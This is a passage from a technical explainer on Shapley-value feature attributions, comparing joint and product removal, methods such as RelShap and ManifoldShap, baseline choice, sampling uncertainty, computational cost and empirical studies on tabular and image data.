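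On their data sets, an average of 64 to 74% of coalitions, depending on the estimator, violated at least one such dependency. The check misses combinations that break no rule but never occur, such as an adult who is two meters tall and weighs 40 kilograms. It can also find false rules. In a small table where every applicant has a different age, age appears to determine every other column.

One way to find inputs that could not occur is to standardize the columns and measure the distance from each composite input to its nearest background row, then do the same for real rows that aren't in the background table. A composite input is suspicious if it is farther from its nearest background row than 99% of those real rows are from theirs. This check catches the tall, light adult without anyone writing a rule for that case.

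A distance check can miss an input that is impossible because of a single column. A pregnant man differs from some real man in one column out of perhaps fifty, so his distance from the data is small. Mismatches between correlated features can also look small. If two standardized features have a correlation of 0.9, the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both 1.4 from the mean, although the second is much less plausible. Rescaling by the covariance matrix changes these distances to 1.0 and 4.5. With many columns, distances become more alike, so the check loses power.

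To check whether composite inputs resemble real data, one can train a flexible classifier to tell the two apart and test it on held-out examples of both. Composite inputs made from a row should stay on the same side of the split as that row. If the classifier does no better than chance, it has found no difference between the composite inputs and the data. If it does well, the composite inputs it classifies most confidently show which combinations are the problem. Slack and colleagues used a classifier of this kind to decide when their biased models should switch behavior.

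If a classifier can distinguish composite inputs from real ones, some combinations of feature values are more common among the composites than in the data, but they aren't necessarily impossible. If it can't, the classifier may just be weak or the sample small. Pooling all the coalitions can also hide one whose composites are easy to distinguish from real inputs, so it helps to report results by which features are kept or by how many.

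None of the checks shows whether the model behaves strangely on the flagged inputs. This may not matter if those inputs are rare. For a model with outputs between 0 and 1, changing the outputs on 2% of a coalition's composite inputs changes the coalition's value by at most 0.02. If at most 2% of each coalition's inputs are flagged, changing the outputs on them changes any Shapley score by at most 0.04. If 60% are flagged, the same bounds are too loose to be reassuring, and the analyst needs a remedy.

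### Removing linked columns as one group

The simplest remedy is to treat linked columns as a single feature and keep or remove them together. The three category columns then count as one feature in the Shapley formula, and every replacement copies all three from the same row. This also works with product removal if the analyst draws once per group instead of once per column.

Suppose one model returns the value of column A, and another returns 1 if column A is 1 and columns B and C are both 0, and returns 0 otherwise. The two models agree on every valid input. For an input in category A, joint removal by column gives A, B and C scores of ⅔, 0 and 0 for the first model and ⅓, ⅙ and ⅙ for the second. If the columns are grouped and removed together, the category's score is ⅔ for both models.

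Grouping features loses detail, because the group gets one score with no indication of how to divide it among its members. This matters little for the columns of one categorical feature, since the reader wants to know about "category A" anyway, but it may matter for height, weight and BMI. Grouping can also change the scores of features outside the group. If the model contains a pure three-way interaction, each feature normally gets a third of it, but if two of the features are merged, the remaining feature gets half.

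Grouping columns does not prevent off-distribution inputs caused by dependence *between* groups. If every column depends on every other, preventing such inputs requires putting all the columns in one group, which produces only one score.

### Columns computed from others: RelShap

RelShap, the method Lee and colleagues propose, still scores each feature separately but limits the replacements to combinations that satisfy the rules. Their example is a table of loan applicants in which age determines life stage ("young", "middle" or "older"). Ordinary joint removal can keep an age of 35 and copy "older" from another applicant. RelShap sets life stage to "middle" whenever it keeps the age of 35, and fills in the other columns as usual. For one rejected applicant, this lowered life stage's score from 0.23, the highest of any feature, to exactly 0, leaving age with the highest score.

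They then built a test with only these two features and a known answer. The model returns 1 for applicants over 50 and 0 for everyone else, but adds a penalty if age and life stage contradict each other. The penalty depends on life stage and on a multiplier that they raised from 0 to 10. The penalty never applies to a real applicant, so the model depends only on age for real data.

| Method | Coalitions that violate the rule |
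|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 31.8% |
| ManifoldShap | 5.1% |
| Conditional removal (estimated) | 4.8% |
| RelShap | 0% |

As the penalty grew, KernelSHAP ranked life stage first for more and more applicants. Estimated conditional removal and ManifoldShap (described below) were less sensitive to the penalty, but they also ranked life stage first for a substantial share of applicants. RelShap ranked age first every time.

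The 0% is partly built into the test, because the penalty applies exactly when an input breaks the rule that RelShap enforces. More informatively, both estimated methods missed this rule even though it is easy to write down. Conditional removal would never break it either if it used exact conditional probabilities.

RelShap doesn't guarantee a score of zero for a feature the model doesn't use. Life stage adds no information once age is kept, but keeping the life stage "older" without the age still rules out young applicants, which can change the average output. Lee and colleagues therefore warn that the score of exactly 0 in the loan example may not hold in other cases.

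The method also depends on the extracted rules being correct. Lee and colleagues ask users to inspect them, since a false rule found in a small data set would distort the explanations. An optional mode that traces rows back to their source records increases this risk. Only one applicant in the example is 35, so keeping the age in this mode also fixes the applicant's employment status and total transactions, even though this link is a coincidence in one table and not evidence about 35-year-olds in general.

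Extracting the rules takes little computing time. It took at most 12 seconds on seven of nine data sets, 99 seconds on the eighth and 483 on the ninth, and the analyst does it only once. The analyst recovers some of that time later, because coalitions that the rules make equivalent can share model runs. For example, with three features, one of which determines another, there are six distinct coalitions instead of eight.

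### Weighting by density: Joint Baseline Shapley

Many implausible inputs break no rule, and one response is to give them less weight. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, multiply the model's output by the probability density of the input, p. *Joint Baseline Shapley* uses a single reference input r:

v(S) = f(x_S, r) × p(x_S, r)

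The random-baseline version averages this product over many draws of r. An input that can't occur has a density of zero, so it contributes nothing, regardless of what the model returns for it.

Yeh and colleagues wanted scores that nobody could manipulate by changing the model where data are rare. They argue that even exact conditional removal allows this, because an unusual applicant's scores may average over inputs so rare that changing the model there barely affects its test accuracy. Their own method prevents it by limiting how much such changes can affect the scores. If the change in the model, multiplied by the density, never exceeds δ, then no coalition value changes by more than δ. They also prove that their value function is the only one that satisfies a list of axioms they consider desirable. Their method needs one model run per coalition for each reference input, whereas they estimate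 that sampling from conditional distributions takes 10 to 100 runs.

Taufiq and colleagues object that these scores explain f × p instead of f. In their example, x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal features and f = exp(x₁²/2), which doesn't depend on x₂. The density p is proportional to exp(−x₁²/2 − x₂²/2), so x₁ cancels in f × p and only x₂ remains. As a result, x₁ scores 0 and x₂ gets all the credit. The example is somewhat artificial because f has an infinite average, so ordinary scores measured from that average don't exist.

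The objection holds in simpler cases too. Suppose the moving company recommends everyone, so f = 1 for every input. The explained applicant is a man who lifts well, and the reference is a woman who doesn't. The coalition values are the shares of each kind of applicant in the data: 0.1 with nothing kept, 0.4 with "male" kept, 0 with "lifts well" kept and 0.5 with both. "Male" scores ½ (0.4 − 0.1) + ½ (0.5 − 0) = 0.4 and "lifts well" scores 0, so the model appears to favor men because the data contain more of them, even though its output is the same for everyone.

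This robustness has serious drawbacks. The scores no longer add up to a difference in predictions, and a reader can't tell whether a feature has a high score because the model uses it or because its value is common.

### Restricting the draws: ManifoldShap

Taufiq and colleagues propose using the density, or a classifier, only to decide which composite inputs to accept. Their method, ManifoldShap, averages the unweighted output over the accepted inputs:

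v(S) = E[ f(x_S, R) | (x_S, R) lies in Z ]

Z is a region of plausible inputs that must include the input being explained. In practice, the analyst makes the usual joint draws, discards those outside Z and averages the model's outputs on the rest. Changing the model outside Z can't affect the scores.

Z can come from a classifier like the one described above, or from a density estimate with a cutoff that leaves, say, 99.9% of real rows inside. Density estimates need a lot of data when there are many features. With kernel density estimation, a standard method, halving the squared error takes about 3 times as many rows with 2 features and 64 times as many with 20, based on the error rate that Taufiq and colleagues give. For larger tables, they used a variational autoencoder, a neural network that can approximate a density.

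ManifoldShap tolerates poor density estimates because it uses them only to decide which side of the cutoff an input falls on. Taufiq and colleagues tested this with 50 features, each pair correlated at 0.9, and a model that returned x₁ inside the region but added 10x₂ outside it. ManifoldShap gave x₁ the largest score for 79 to 81% of inputs, whether it used a crude density estimate or the exact density. The random-baseline version of Joint Baseline Shapley did so for 10 to 18% of inputs, and for only 13% with the exact density, so poor estimates don't explain its low rate.

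When the same setup had 100, 200 or 500 features, joint removal ranked x₂ first for more than 90% of inputs. ManifoldShap ranked x₁ first for more than 80%, and the conditional and density-weighted scores ranked x₁ first for fewer than half.

These tests favor ManifoldShap because the researchers altered the models in exactly the regions the method excludes. Their tests on real crime data also used altered models. A two-feature test is more balanced because it included an unaltered model, f = x₁. The features had a correlation of 0.85, and the interventional scores treated x₁ as a cause of x₂, so they aren't quite the same as scores from joint removal.

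| Method | x₂ ranked first, unaltered model | x₂ ranked first, model altered outside the region |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0% | more than 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |
| Density-weighted | about 20% | more than 10% |
| Conditional | more than 30% | more than 10% |

The 4% in the first column measures the harm the protection does when nothing is wrong with the model. A feature the model doesn't use can still get a score, because it can affect which draws the method accepts. For the company's "male only" model, Z contains the three kinds of applicant in the data. Keeping "lifts well" then excludes every woman, so lifting gets the same score as "male", 0.05, which is also its score under conditional removal. Taufiq and colleagues prove that an unused feature scores zero if Z is a box, meaning that each feature has a fixed allowed range whatever the values of the others. But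 a box can't exclude an implausible combination of values that are each plausible alone.

The drawback grows as the region gets thinner. When Taufiq and colleagues raised the correlation between two features to 0.99, ManifoldShap's scores became very similar to conditional ones, because the only replacements left fitted the kept values closely. A thinner region also means discarding more draws. In the example with ten categories, keeping the active column leaves one joint draw in ten usable, so only about 10 of 100 draws count towards the average.

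The same filter can be applied to product draws, but it doesn't turn them into joint draws. For example, if three categories have shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, and each category's column is drawn separately, about 95% of the valid combinations fall in the largest category.

An auditor has another reason to be careful with ManifoldShap, which ignores how a model treats the inputs it filters out. For the man who lifts well, it gives "male" a score of 0 and "lifts well" a score of 0.5 under both model A and model B, because the models differ only on women who lift well, and the filter discards them. If such a woman later applies, model A will reject her, which the auditor could not have predicted from the filtered scores.

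## Choosing the baseline data and the number of draws

The remedies in the previous section control which composite inputs reach the model, but the analyst must still choose which inputs to compare the prediction with. Shapley scores explain how a prediction differs from the average output over the baseline data, so changing those data changes the difference being explained, under both joint and product removal.

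Merrick and Taly give the example of software that grades a student's work B+. A student who asks why probably wants to know what kept the work from an A−, so the useful references are the A− submissions and not the whole class.

In the moving company's model, the score for "male" depends heavily on which rows form the baseline. For the man who lifts well, the score under joint removal is 0.05 when the baseline is all applicants, 0 when the baseline contains only men, and 0.5 when it contains only women, none of whom lift well. A company could hide its treatment of women through its choice of rows, so a report of Shapley scores should state which rows it used and why.

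### One rejected applicant and two groups of references

Merrick and Taly trained a model on data from the lender LendingClub to predict whether a borrower will default. They explained the model's output for a high-income applicant, 0.28, which was too high for the applicant to be accepted. A positive score in the table means that the feature raised the predicted risk.

| Baseline and scheme | Base value | Recently opened accounts | Address | Credit score | Income | Debt-to-income ratio |
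|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants, joint | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All applicants, product | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants, joint | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The applicant's credit score, income and debt ratio seem to play no part when the baseline is all applicants, but they account for 0.07 of the 0.23 difference in predicted risk when the baseline is accepted applicants. Most applicants would also be rejected, so comparing this applicant with all of them reveals little about how the applicant differs from people who got a loan. Switching to product removal changed the rounded scores by at most 0.01, less than changing the baseline group did.

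### What product removal does to a chosen group

Product removal keeps the distribution of each feature in the chosen group but loses the group's typical combinations of feature values. This matters most when the analyst selects the group by the model's output, because the selection can make features dependent.

Suppose a lender accepts anyone with a high income *or* a good credit score. Each trait occurs in half of all applicants, independently of the other. Accepted applicants are then equally likely to have only a high income, only a good score, or both. Each trait occurs in two-thirds of this group, so product removal draws an applicant with neither trait, whom the lender would reject, in ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/9 of cases.

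These are the scores for a rejected applicant with neither trait, where acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as 0:

| Baseline | Joint: base value | Joint: each score | Product: base value | Product: each score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.75 | −0.375 | 0.75 | −0.375 |
| Accepted applicants | 1 | −0.5 | 0.89 | −0.444 |

The two schemes give the same scores when the baseline is all applicants, but not when it is only the accepted ones. In the second case, only the joint scores add up to −1, the actual difference between this applicant and the accepted group. Discarding the artificial applicants whom the lender would reject doesn't fix the product scheme, because half of the remaining draws have both traits, compared with a third of the real accepted group.

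Under joint removal, the scores for a mixed group are the average of the scores for its parts, weighted by size (Proposition 1). In this example, accepted applicants make up three-quarters of the group, and the rejected ones have scores of zero because they are identical to the explained applicant, so the group's score is ¾ × (−0.5) = −0.375. An analyst who saves the score for each reference can therefore compute the scores for any subgroup later without running the model again. Under product removal, the weighted average, ¾ × (−0.444) = −0.333, does not equal the mixed group's score, so each new group needs new draws.

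### How much the scores vary with the sample

After choosing a group, analysts often use only a sample of it to save time. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much the result depends on which rows are sampled in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They used 100 background rows, as SHAP's tutorials commonly do, and removed features jointly.

For each trained model, the researchers explained the same inputs five times, using a different background sample each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs. They used four data sets, covering credit, income and diabetes, and five types of model, including decision trees and neural networks. The figures below are for random background samples and FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. Of the five types, it had the top three features that changed most often between runs.

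| Data set | Inputs explained | Pairs of runs with a different top feature | Inputs whose top feature changed at least once | Pairs of runs with a different top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% | 49% |

The scores themselves changed little. Hwang and colleagues also measured the distance between the score vectors, and it almost never exceeded their threshold for substantial disagreement. But when several features have similar scores, a small change is enough to reorder them. This instability is serious for a lender that must name the main reasons for a refusal, because the lender reports the order.

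In one extreme case, the model confidently predicted bad credit for a German Credit applicant, with a probability of 0.94, yet no feature ranked in the top three in more than three of the five runs. The number of existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. For the median applicant, three features stayed in the top three in at least four of the runs.

Larger samples reduced the disagreement. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with a different top three fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, the disagreement disappeared when every run used all 313 training rows. On German Credit, 9 to 13% of pairs still differed for the neural networks when most methods used all 790 rows. That data set has 16 features and therefore 65,536 coalitions. KernelSHAP evaluated at most 1,024 of them, so its scores also depend on which ones it used. The other data sets have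 at most ten features, few enough to cover every coalition.

Choosing representative rows made less difference. When a compression method picked the 100 rows, the top feature on Give Me Some Credit still differed in 32% of pairs, and on the two smaller data sets it differed slightly more often than with random rows.

### Clustered backgrounds

Another way to shrink the background is to cluster it with k-means and replace each cluster with its center. The scores then hardly change from run to run. But Hwang and colleagues point out that a clustered background defines a different quantity, so stable scores may not be close to those from the full data.

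They compared scores from clustered backgrounds and from random rows with scores from the full training set. For decision trees on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those for the full data in 89% of comparisons with clustered backgrounds and 6% with random rows. The same comparison for neural networks is less reliable, because the model's output itself differed between some of the sampled and full-data runs.

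Replacing the baseline data with cluster centers keeps the dependence between features across clusters but loses it within them. For f = x₁x₂, weighting each center by the size of its cluster gives the full-data base value minus the average covariance within clusters. With a single cluster, the center is the row of column means, and the base value equals the one from product removal. More clusters bring it closer to the one from joint removal.

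Clustering can also change the scores of an additive model, on which joint and product removal always agree. If f = x₁² and half of the background values are −1 and half are 1, the base value is 1. Their common center is 0, which gives a base value of 0. (SHAP's k-means summary rounds each coordinate to the nearest value in the data, which limits such cases, but the rounded center still need not be a real row.)

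The weights also need checking. According to Hwang and colleagues, KernelSHAP weights the centers by cluster size, but the masker for SHAP's permutation explainer ignores the weights, so a cluster of five unusual rows counts as much as a cluster of five thousand.

### Confidence intervals from single-reference scores

Repeating the whole analysis with new samples is one way to see how uncertain the scores are. Merrick and Taly's method needs only one sample. Proposition 1 makes each score an average over references, so the usual formula for the uncertainty of an average applies. With N independently drawn references, a 95% confidence interval is

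average score ± 1.96 × s / √N

where s is the standard deviation of the feature's N single-reference scores. If the analyst estimates those scores from random orderings, the same formula covers both sources of error, provided each estimate is unbiased and the orderings are drawn independently of the references. The sampling procedure from the section on computing the scores meets both conditions. KernelSHAP may not, because Merrick and Taly know of no proof that its regression on a sample of coalitions is unbiased.

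With 100 references, the score for hour of the day in the bike-rental prediction was about −10, with an interval from −36 to 15, so the sample was too small to determine the sign. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1.

The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of N, so an interval ten times narrower takes about a hundred times as many references. An analyst can use a small pilot sample to estimate how many are needed. The first interval implies a standard deviation of about 130 rentals, so an interval of ±5 would need (1.96 × 130 / 5)², or roughly 2,600 references.

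Ranking two features by comparing their separate intervals can mislead, because their scores come from the same references and may rise and fall together. If both scores are positive, it is better to subtract one from the other for each reference and compute an interval for the average difference.

With product removal, an analyst can make a million artificial rows from 100 real ones, but an interval calculated from the artificial rows alone will be too narrow because it ignores the uncertainty from having only 100 real rows. Suppose f = x₁x₂ and the features are independent fair coin flips (0 or 1), so the true base value is 0.25. The product base value from 100 real rows is the product of the two column means, which has a standard error of about 0.035. Using a million artificial rows reduces the calculated standard error to 0.0004, but this includes only the error from sampling those rows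 from the table. To include the uncertainty in the table itself, the analyst can resample the 100 real rows with replacement, make new product draws from the resampled rows, and repeat the whole calculation many times.

Joint removal has a standard error of 0.043 in this example, so product removal is slightly more precise. Product removal can combine every value of one feature with every value of the other, which is valid here because the features are independent.

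### When the average hides the effects

A feature can be important even if it has a narrow interval around zero, because large positive and negative scores can cancel, as they did for hour of the day in the bike-rental model.

The same thing happened to the debt ratio of the LendingClub applicant, which scored 0.00 against all applicants. Merrick and Taly divided the references into five clusters with similar scores. The debt ratio lowered the predicted risk against two clusters that made up 29% of the references, with scores of −0.05 and −0.06, and raised it against another that made up 24%, with a score of 0.04.

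Averaging can also dilute a large effect that occurs in few comparisons. Merrick and Taly explained why a model gave a well-educated person a low probability of earning more than $50,000. The person had no capital gains, and that feature's average score was only −0.03 across all references, but −0.70 against a group that made up 4.4% of them and had an average prediction of 0.99. More than half of the references had low predictions like the person's own, and every feature scored close to zero against them. These references mostly pulled the averages towards zero without helping to explain the low prediction.

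Merrick and Taly recommend plotting the single-reference scores, or at least reporting their variance or interquartile range, before relying on the average. Clustering gives more detail, although they chose the number of clusters arbitrarily. Under product removal, the references are artificial rows, so a cluster may describe a kind of person who doesn't exist.

### The cost of exact scores

Joint removal needs one model run per background row to compute each coalition value exactly. With 10 features and 100 rows, all 1,024 coalitions take about 102,000 runs. Hwang and colleagues worked at this scale on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, where explaining 9,000 applicants took about 24 hours on a single data-center graphics card.

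Under product removal, removing k features gives n^k combinations, which add up to (n + 1)^d over all coalitions, or about 10²⁰ in the same example. Fewer of these are distinct if values repeat. For example, ten yes-or-no features have only 1,024 possible inputs, so the analyst can run the model once on each and calculate every coalition value, under either scheme, by weighting the outputs.

When the average over the baseline distribution can't be computed exactly, the analyst has to sample. The number of possible combinations then doesn't matter, because a thousand product draws take the same number of model runs as a thousand joint draws, and in both cases the error depends on the variance of the outputs and the number of draws.

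### Where independence makes exact scores easier

For some models, an analyst can calculate the average over independent draws with algebra instead of running the model on every combination. In a decision tree, for example, the probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities of satisfying its conditions on each feature, so the analyst can calculate the average output in one pass over the leaves.

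Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that if the features are independent and each has finitely many values, computing Shapley scores is as hard as computing the model's expected output, apart from a polynomial amount of extra work. They define the scores with conditional removal, which is the same as product removal when the features are independent. The theorem also covers product removal when the real features are dependent, because product removal draws each feature independently.

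One direction is immediate, since the expected output is the prediction minus the sum of the scores. The other direction works as follows:

1. Keep each feature with probability q and otherwise draw it from its marginal distribution. The resulting features are still independent, so a method for computing expected outputs also gives the average output for this mixture.
2. That average is a sum of coalition values in which v(S) has the weight q^|S| (1 − q)^(d − |S|). It depends on q and on the total of the coalition values for each size of S.
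3. Computing the average for d + 1 different values of q gives enough linear equations to solve for those totals.
4. The Shapley weights depend only on the size of S, so the totals are sufficient. To score feature i, repeat the calculation for the other features with i fixed at each of its values.

Joint removal breaks step 1, because the features in the mixture are no longer independent.

By this theorem, exact product scores take polynomial time to compute for linear regression, decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. For logistic regression and neural networks with sigmoid activations, the problem is #P-hard, so researchers don't expect a fast exact algorithm to exist. The result for logistic regression applies to predicted probabilities, not to the additive log-odds. Hardness results concern exact answers in the worst case, so they don't rule out good estimates from sampling.

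Van den Broeck and colleagues also prove that, under conditional removal, computing scores from the empirical distribution (the rows of a data set) is #P-hard even for a model that just returns one feature. This result is easy to misapply to joint removal, where that feature's score is its value minus its column mean and every other feature scores zero. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) gives polynomial-time results for joint and fixed-baseline removal with several types of model, even when the features follow a hidden Markov model, which allows dependence along a sequence. Independence therefore helps make computation tractable but is not always necessary.

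### Models built from products

The moving company's model is a product of its two features, and models with this form have a particularly simple solution. Mohammadi and colleagues consider any model that is a sum of products with one factor per feature, which includes tree ensembles. For a single product and a single reference, the score of feature i is

φ_i = (u_i − a_i) × ∫₀¹ ∏_{j≠i} [ (1 − t) a_j + t u_j ] dt

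where u_j is feature j's factor at the explained input and a_j is its factor at the reference. The integral replaces the sum over coalitions. Its integrand is a polynomial in t, so evaluating it at d/2 well-chosen points (rounded up) and taking a weighted sum gives the exact answer.

Joint removal needs one such calculation for each background row, followed by an average. Product removal needs only one in total, with a_j set to the average of feature j's factor over the background, because the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages. In the mover example these averages are 0.9 for "male" and 0.5 for "lifts well", and both factors are 1 for the explained applicant:

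φ(male) = (1 − 0.9) × ∫₀¹ (0.5 + 0.5t) dt = 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075

φ(lifts well) = (1 − 0.5) × ∫₀¹ (0.9 + 0.1t) dt = 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475

These are the product scores from the earlier sections, computed without listing coalitions or replacements. The average must be taken over the factors, not the feature values, because the average of a factor such as exp(x) generally differs from exp of the average x.

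Mohammadi and colleagues tested joint removal on a Cox model with 396,065 features and 30 background patients. The exact calculation took 311 seconds per patient on a graphics card. Using 41 to 53 evaluation points instead of 198,033 reduced this to 0.36 seconds, with a guaranteed numerical error of at most 10⁻⁶ in exact arithmetic. By their formula for the amount of computation, product removal would take about a thirtieth of the work for the same number of points, since it replaces 30 sets of factors with one. The error guarantee applies only to the calculation with those 30 patients, and using a different 30 could change the scores by far more than 10⁻⁶.

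## How large the differences are on real data

The examples so far mostly use models and data chosen to make the two schemes disagree. Real models may combine dependent features only weakly, in which case the choice hardly matters. Two studies, from 2019 and 2020, and a 2026 audit measured the difference directly.

### Tables with a handful of features

In 2019, Merrick and Taly trained boosted decision trees (LightGBM with default settings) on three data sets, kept the five most useful features of each, and explained one prediction per model. The bike-rental model learned from hourly data for 2011. Its forecast of 210 rentals, familiar from the earlier sections, was for 9 p.m. on May 8, 2012:

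| | Joint | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 151 | 141 |
| Hour | 3 | 6 |
| Temperature | 47 | 50 |
| Working day | 1 | 1 |
| Humidity | 7 | 9 |
| Season | 2 | 3 |
| Sum of scores | 60 | 69 |

The product scores are 9 higher in total, and the product base value is 10 lower. The two differences should be equal in size, and they differ by 1 because of rounding. The features rank in the same order under both schemes.

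The 95% confidence intervals under each scheme were about ±0.4 for humidity and ±2.5 for hour, so humidity's rise of 2 is real, but hour's rise of 3 could be partly noise.

Working day has the same rounded score in both columns. This fits the earlier argument that its strong interaction with the hour should add little to the gap, though one rounded score is weak evidence. The four features whose scores changed are related through the weather and the calendar. Warm, dry hours are more common in the daytime and in summer. If the model predicts extra rentals when these conditions coincide, its average over real hours will be higher than its average over shuffled ones.

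The second model is the income model from the previous section, which gave the well-educated person a probability of about 0.06:

| | Joint | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Marital status | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Relationship | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Capital gain | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Education | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Age | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Sum of scores | −0.18 | −0.13 |

Here the sums differ by exactly 0.05, which is the difference between the base values. Marital status and relationship account for 0.04 of that difference. The relationship column records a person's role in the household, such as husband or wife, so it largely repeats marital status. Drawing the two columns separately gives the model husbands who have never married.

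The order changes too. Relationship ranks second under joint removal and capital gain ranks second under product removal, so a report of the top two reasons for this prediction would depend on the scheme. But the scores involved differ by only one or two hundredths.

On the third model, which predicts loan defaults, no rounded score changed by more than 0.01, as the previous section reported. Merrick and Taly also explained all three predictions with uniform removal, which gives a sense of scale:

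| Model | Largest change from joint to product | Largest change from joint to uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 3 (hour and temperature) | 13 (temperature) |
| Income | 0.02 (marital status and relationship) | 0.76 (capital gain) |
| Loan default | 0.01 (credit score and income) | 0.07 (recently opened accounts) |

The 0.76 is an artifact of uniform draws. More than 90% of people in the income data have no capital gain, but a draw from the whole range is almost never exactly zero. So nearly every comparison is with someone who has a capital gain, and the feature's score falls to −0.79.

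These models may understate the gap between joint and product removal. Merrick and Taly left out the "feels like" temperature because its correlation with temperature was 0.98, and cutting each model to five features probably removed other near-duplicates. Production models often keep such features and may combine them. There are also only three predictions, and Merrick and Taly picked two of them because they looked odd.

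### More predictions from census data

In a 2020 study that covered more cases, Covert and colleagues trained a LightGBM model with 12 features on census income data and explained its predictions for 256 people, using 512 draws for the removed features. For each person, they calculated the Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between the scores from two removal schemes, then averaged the distances over all the people. Joint and product removal produced "nearly identical" explanations.

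Covert and colleagues suggest two reasons. The features in this data set may not depend strongly on one another, or the model may not capture the dependence. The first is hard to reconcile with Merrick and Taly's income example, which appears to use the same census data and has a gap of 0.05 between the base values. The second is more plausible, since dependence affects the gap only where the model combines the dependent features. Covert and colleagues limited their trees to ten leaves, compared with LightGBM's default of 31, and smaller trees can capture fewer interactions.

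The two results may also agree better than they seem to. Covert and colleagues judged similarity against much larger differences, including those from uniform removal. By the same measure, Merrick and Taly's rounded income scores for joint removal are 0.03 from those for product removal and 0.77 from those for uniform removal. A distance of 0.03 would look like zero on a color scale that runs up to 0.77, even though joint and product removal ranked different features second.

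Covert and colleagues' third data set contained the activity of 100 genes in 510 breast cancer patients. They trained a logistic regression to predict the tumor subtype and scored each gene by its effect on the model's error over the whole data set. The Shapley scores from different removal schemes correlated more strongly with one another than with scores from other formulas, such as removing one gene at a time, under the same scheme. It isn't surprising that the formula mattered more than the removal scheme here, since a logistic regression is additive in the log-odds.

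### Images of digits

Covert and colleagues also tested the schemes on MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of handwritten digits in which each of the 784 pixels is a feature. MNIST meets both conditions for a large gap. Neighboring pixels depend strongly on each other because pen strokes are continuous, and a network can recognize a digit only by combining pixels.

The network had 14 layers. A pixel scores well if keeping it reduces the network's loss, an error measure that is low when the network gives the correct digit a high probability. Joint removal fills the missing pixels from another real image, which can leave parts of two digits in one picture. Product removal draws each missing pixel from a different image, which breaks up the strokes and leaves speckle.

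Covert and colleagues examined one image in detail, a 4, and found that product and uniform removal often gave noisy, low-quality explanations. They judged this by eye, partly by checking whether the scores highlighted the empty space at the top that distinguishes a 4 from a 9. They also ran two numerical tests on 100 digits.

### Deletion and insertion tests

*Deletion* and *insertion* tests, which Vitali Petsiuk and colleagues proposed in 2018, measure whether the features with high scores really matter to the model. In Covert and colleagues' version, they work like this:

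1. Rank the pixels by their scores.
2. For deletion, remove the pixels one after another, starting with the most important, and record the loss each time.
3. For insertion, remove the least important pixels first and record the loss in the same way. Read backward, this curve adds the most important pixels first.
4. Measure the area under each curve and divide it by the number of pixels.

If the ranking is good, deleting the top pixels quickly raises the loss, and keeping them should hold the loss down. Higher deletion results and lower insertion results are therefore better.

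The tests have to remove pixels themselves, so they also need a removal scheme. Covert and colleagues tried three. One sets the removed pixels to zero. Another uses a *surrogate*, a second network trained to reproduce the first one's outputs from incomplete images, which approximates conditional removal. The third uses a new classifier trained on images with missing pixels. These are the results for Shapley scores:

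| How the test removes pixels | Deletion: joint | Deletion: product | Insertion: joint | Insertion: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 6.797 | 5.611 | 0.125 | 0.224 |
| Surrogate | 1.451 | 0.888 | 0.025 | 0.027 |
| Classifier trained with missing pixels | 1.781 | 1.060 | 0.023 | 0.024 |

Joint removal does better in every row. Its deletion results are 21%, 63% and 68% higher, but the last two insertion results are nearly the same for both methods.

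Covert and colleagues also scored pixels by removing one at a time. The two schemes are by definition the same when only one pixel is removed, so any difference between their results is due to chance. The deletion results under joint and product removal were 4.289 and 4.316 with zeros, 0.875 and 0.873 with the surrogate, and 1.054 and 1.080 with the third test. These differences are all less than 3%, far smaller than those for the Shapley scores.

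The advantage doesn't hold for every formula. When Covert and colleagues scored each pixel by keeping only that pixel, joint removal did much better in the deletion test with zeros (3.726 to 2.308) but slightly worse with the classifier trained on missing pixels (0.181 to 0.191).

A test can also favor explanations that remove features in the same way as the test does. The deletion results for Shapley scores show how strong this effect is:

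| How the explanation removes pixels | Deletion test with zeros | Deletion test with surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 10.286 | 0.466 |
| Joint | 6.797 | 1.451 |
| Product | 5.611 | 0.888 |
| Uniform | 5.003 | 0.720 |
| Surrogate | 4.443 | 3.151 |

Scores based on zeros rank first when the test uses zeros and last when it uses the surrogate, while scores based on the surrogate do the opposite. So the two columns can't both rank the explanations by how faithful they are to the model in general.

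None of the three tests fills in pixels with joint or product draws, so none directly favors either scheme. But the surrogate approximates conditional removal, which is closer to joint removal than to product removal, at least when nearly all the pixels are missing. When every pixel is removed, joint and conditional removal both average over complete real images. This may partly explain why joint removal has a larger lead in the surrogate test than in the test with zeros.

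The classifier trained with missing pixels similarly favors joint removal, and according to Covert and colleagues it measures how much information the pixels contain, not how the original network uses them. A deletion test that filled in each pixel separately might well narrow or reverse joint removal's lead. The results support joint removal for finding the pixels that carry information about the digit, but they are weaker evidence about which scheme better describes the network's calculations.

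### Tests on financial and medical risk models

The 2026 audit by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, who work at the University of Porto and the fraud-detection company Feedzai, compared eight versions of Shapley scores. It used five data sets, covering maternal health, two kinds of credit, income and card fraud, with 6 to 54 features each. For each data set, the researchers trained a logistic regression and a LightGBM model. (Their "Joint-Marginal" version is product removal.)

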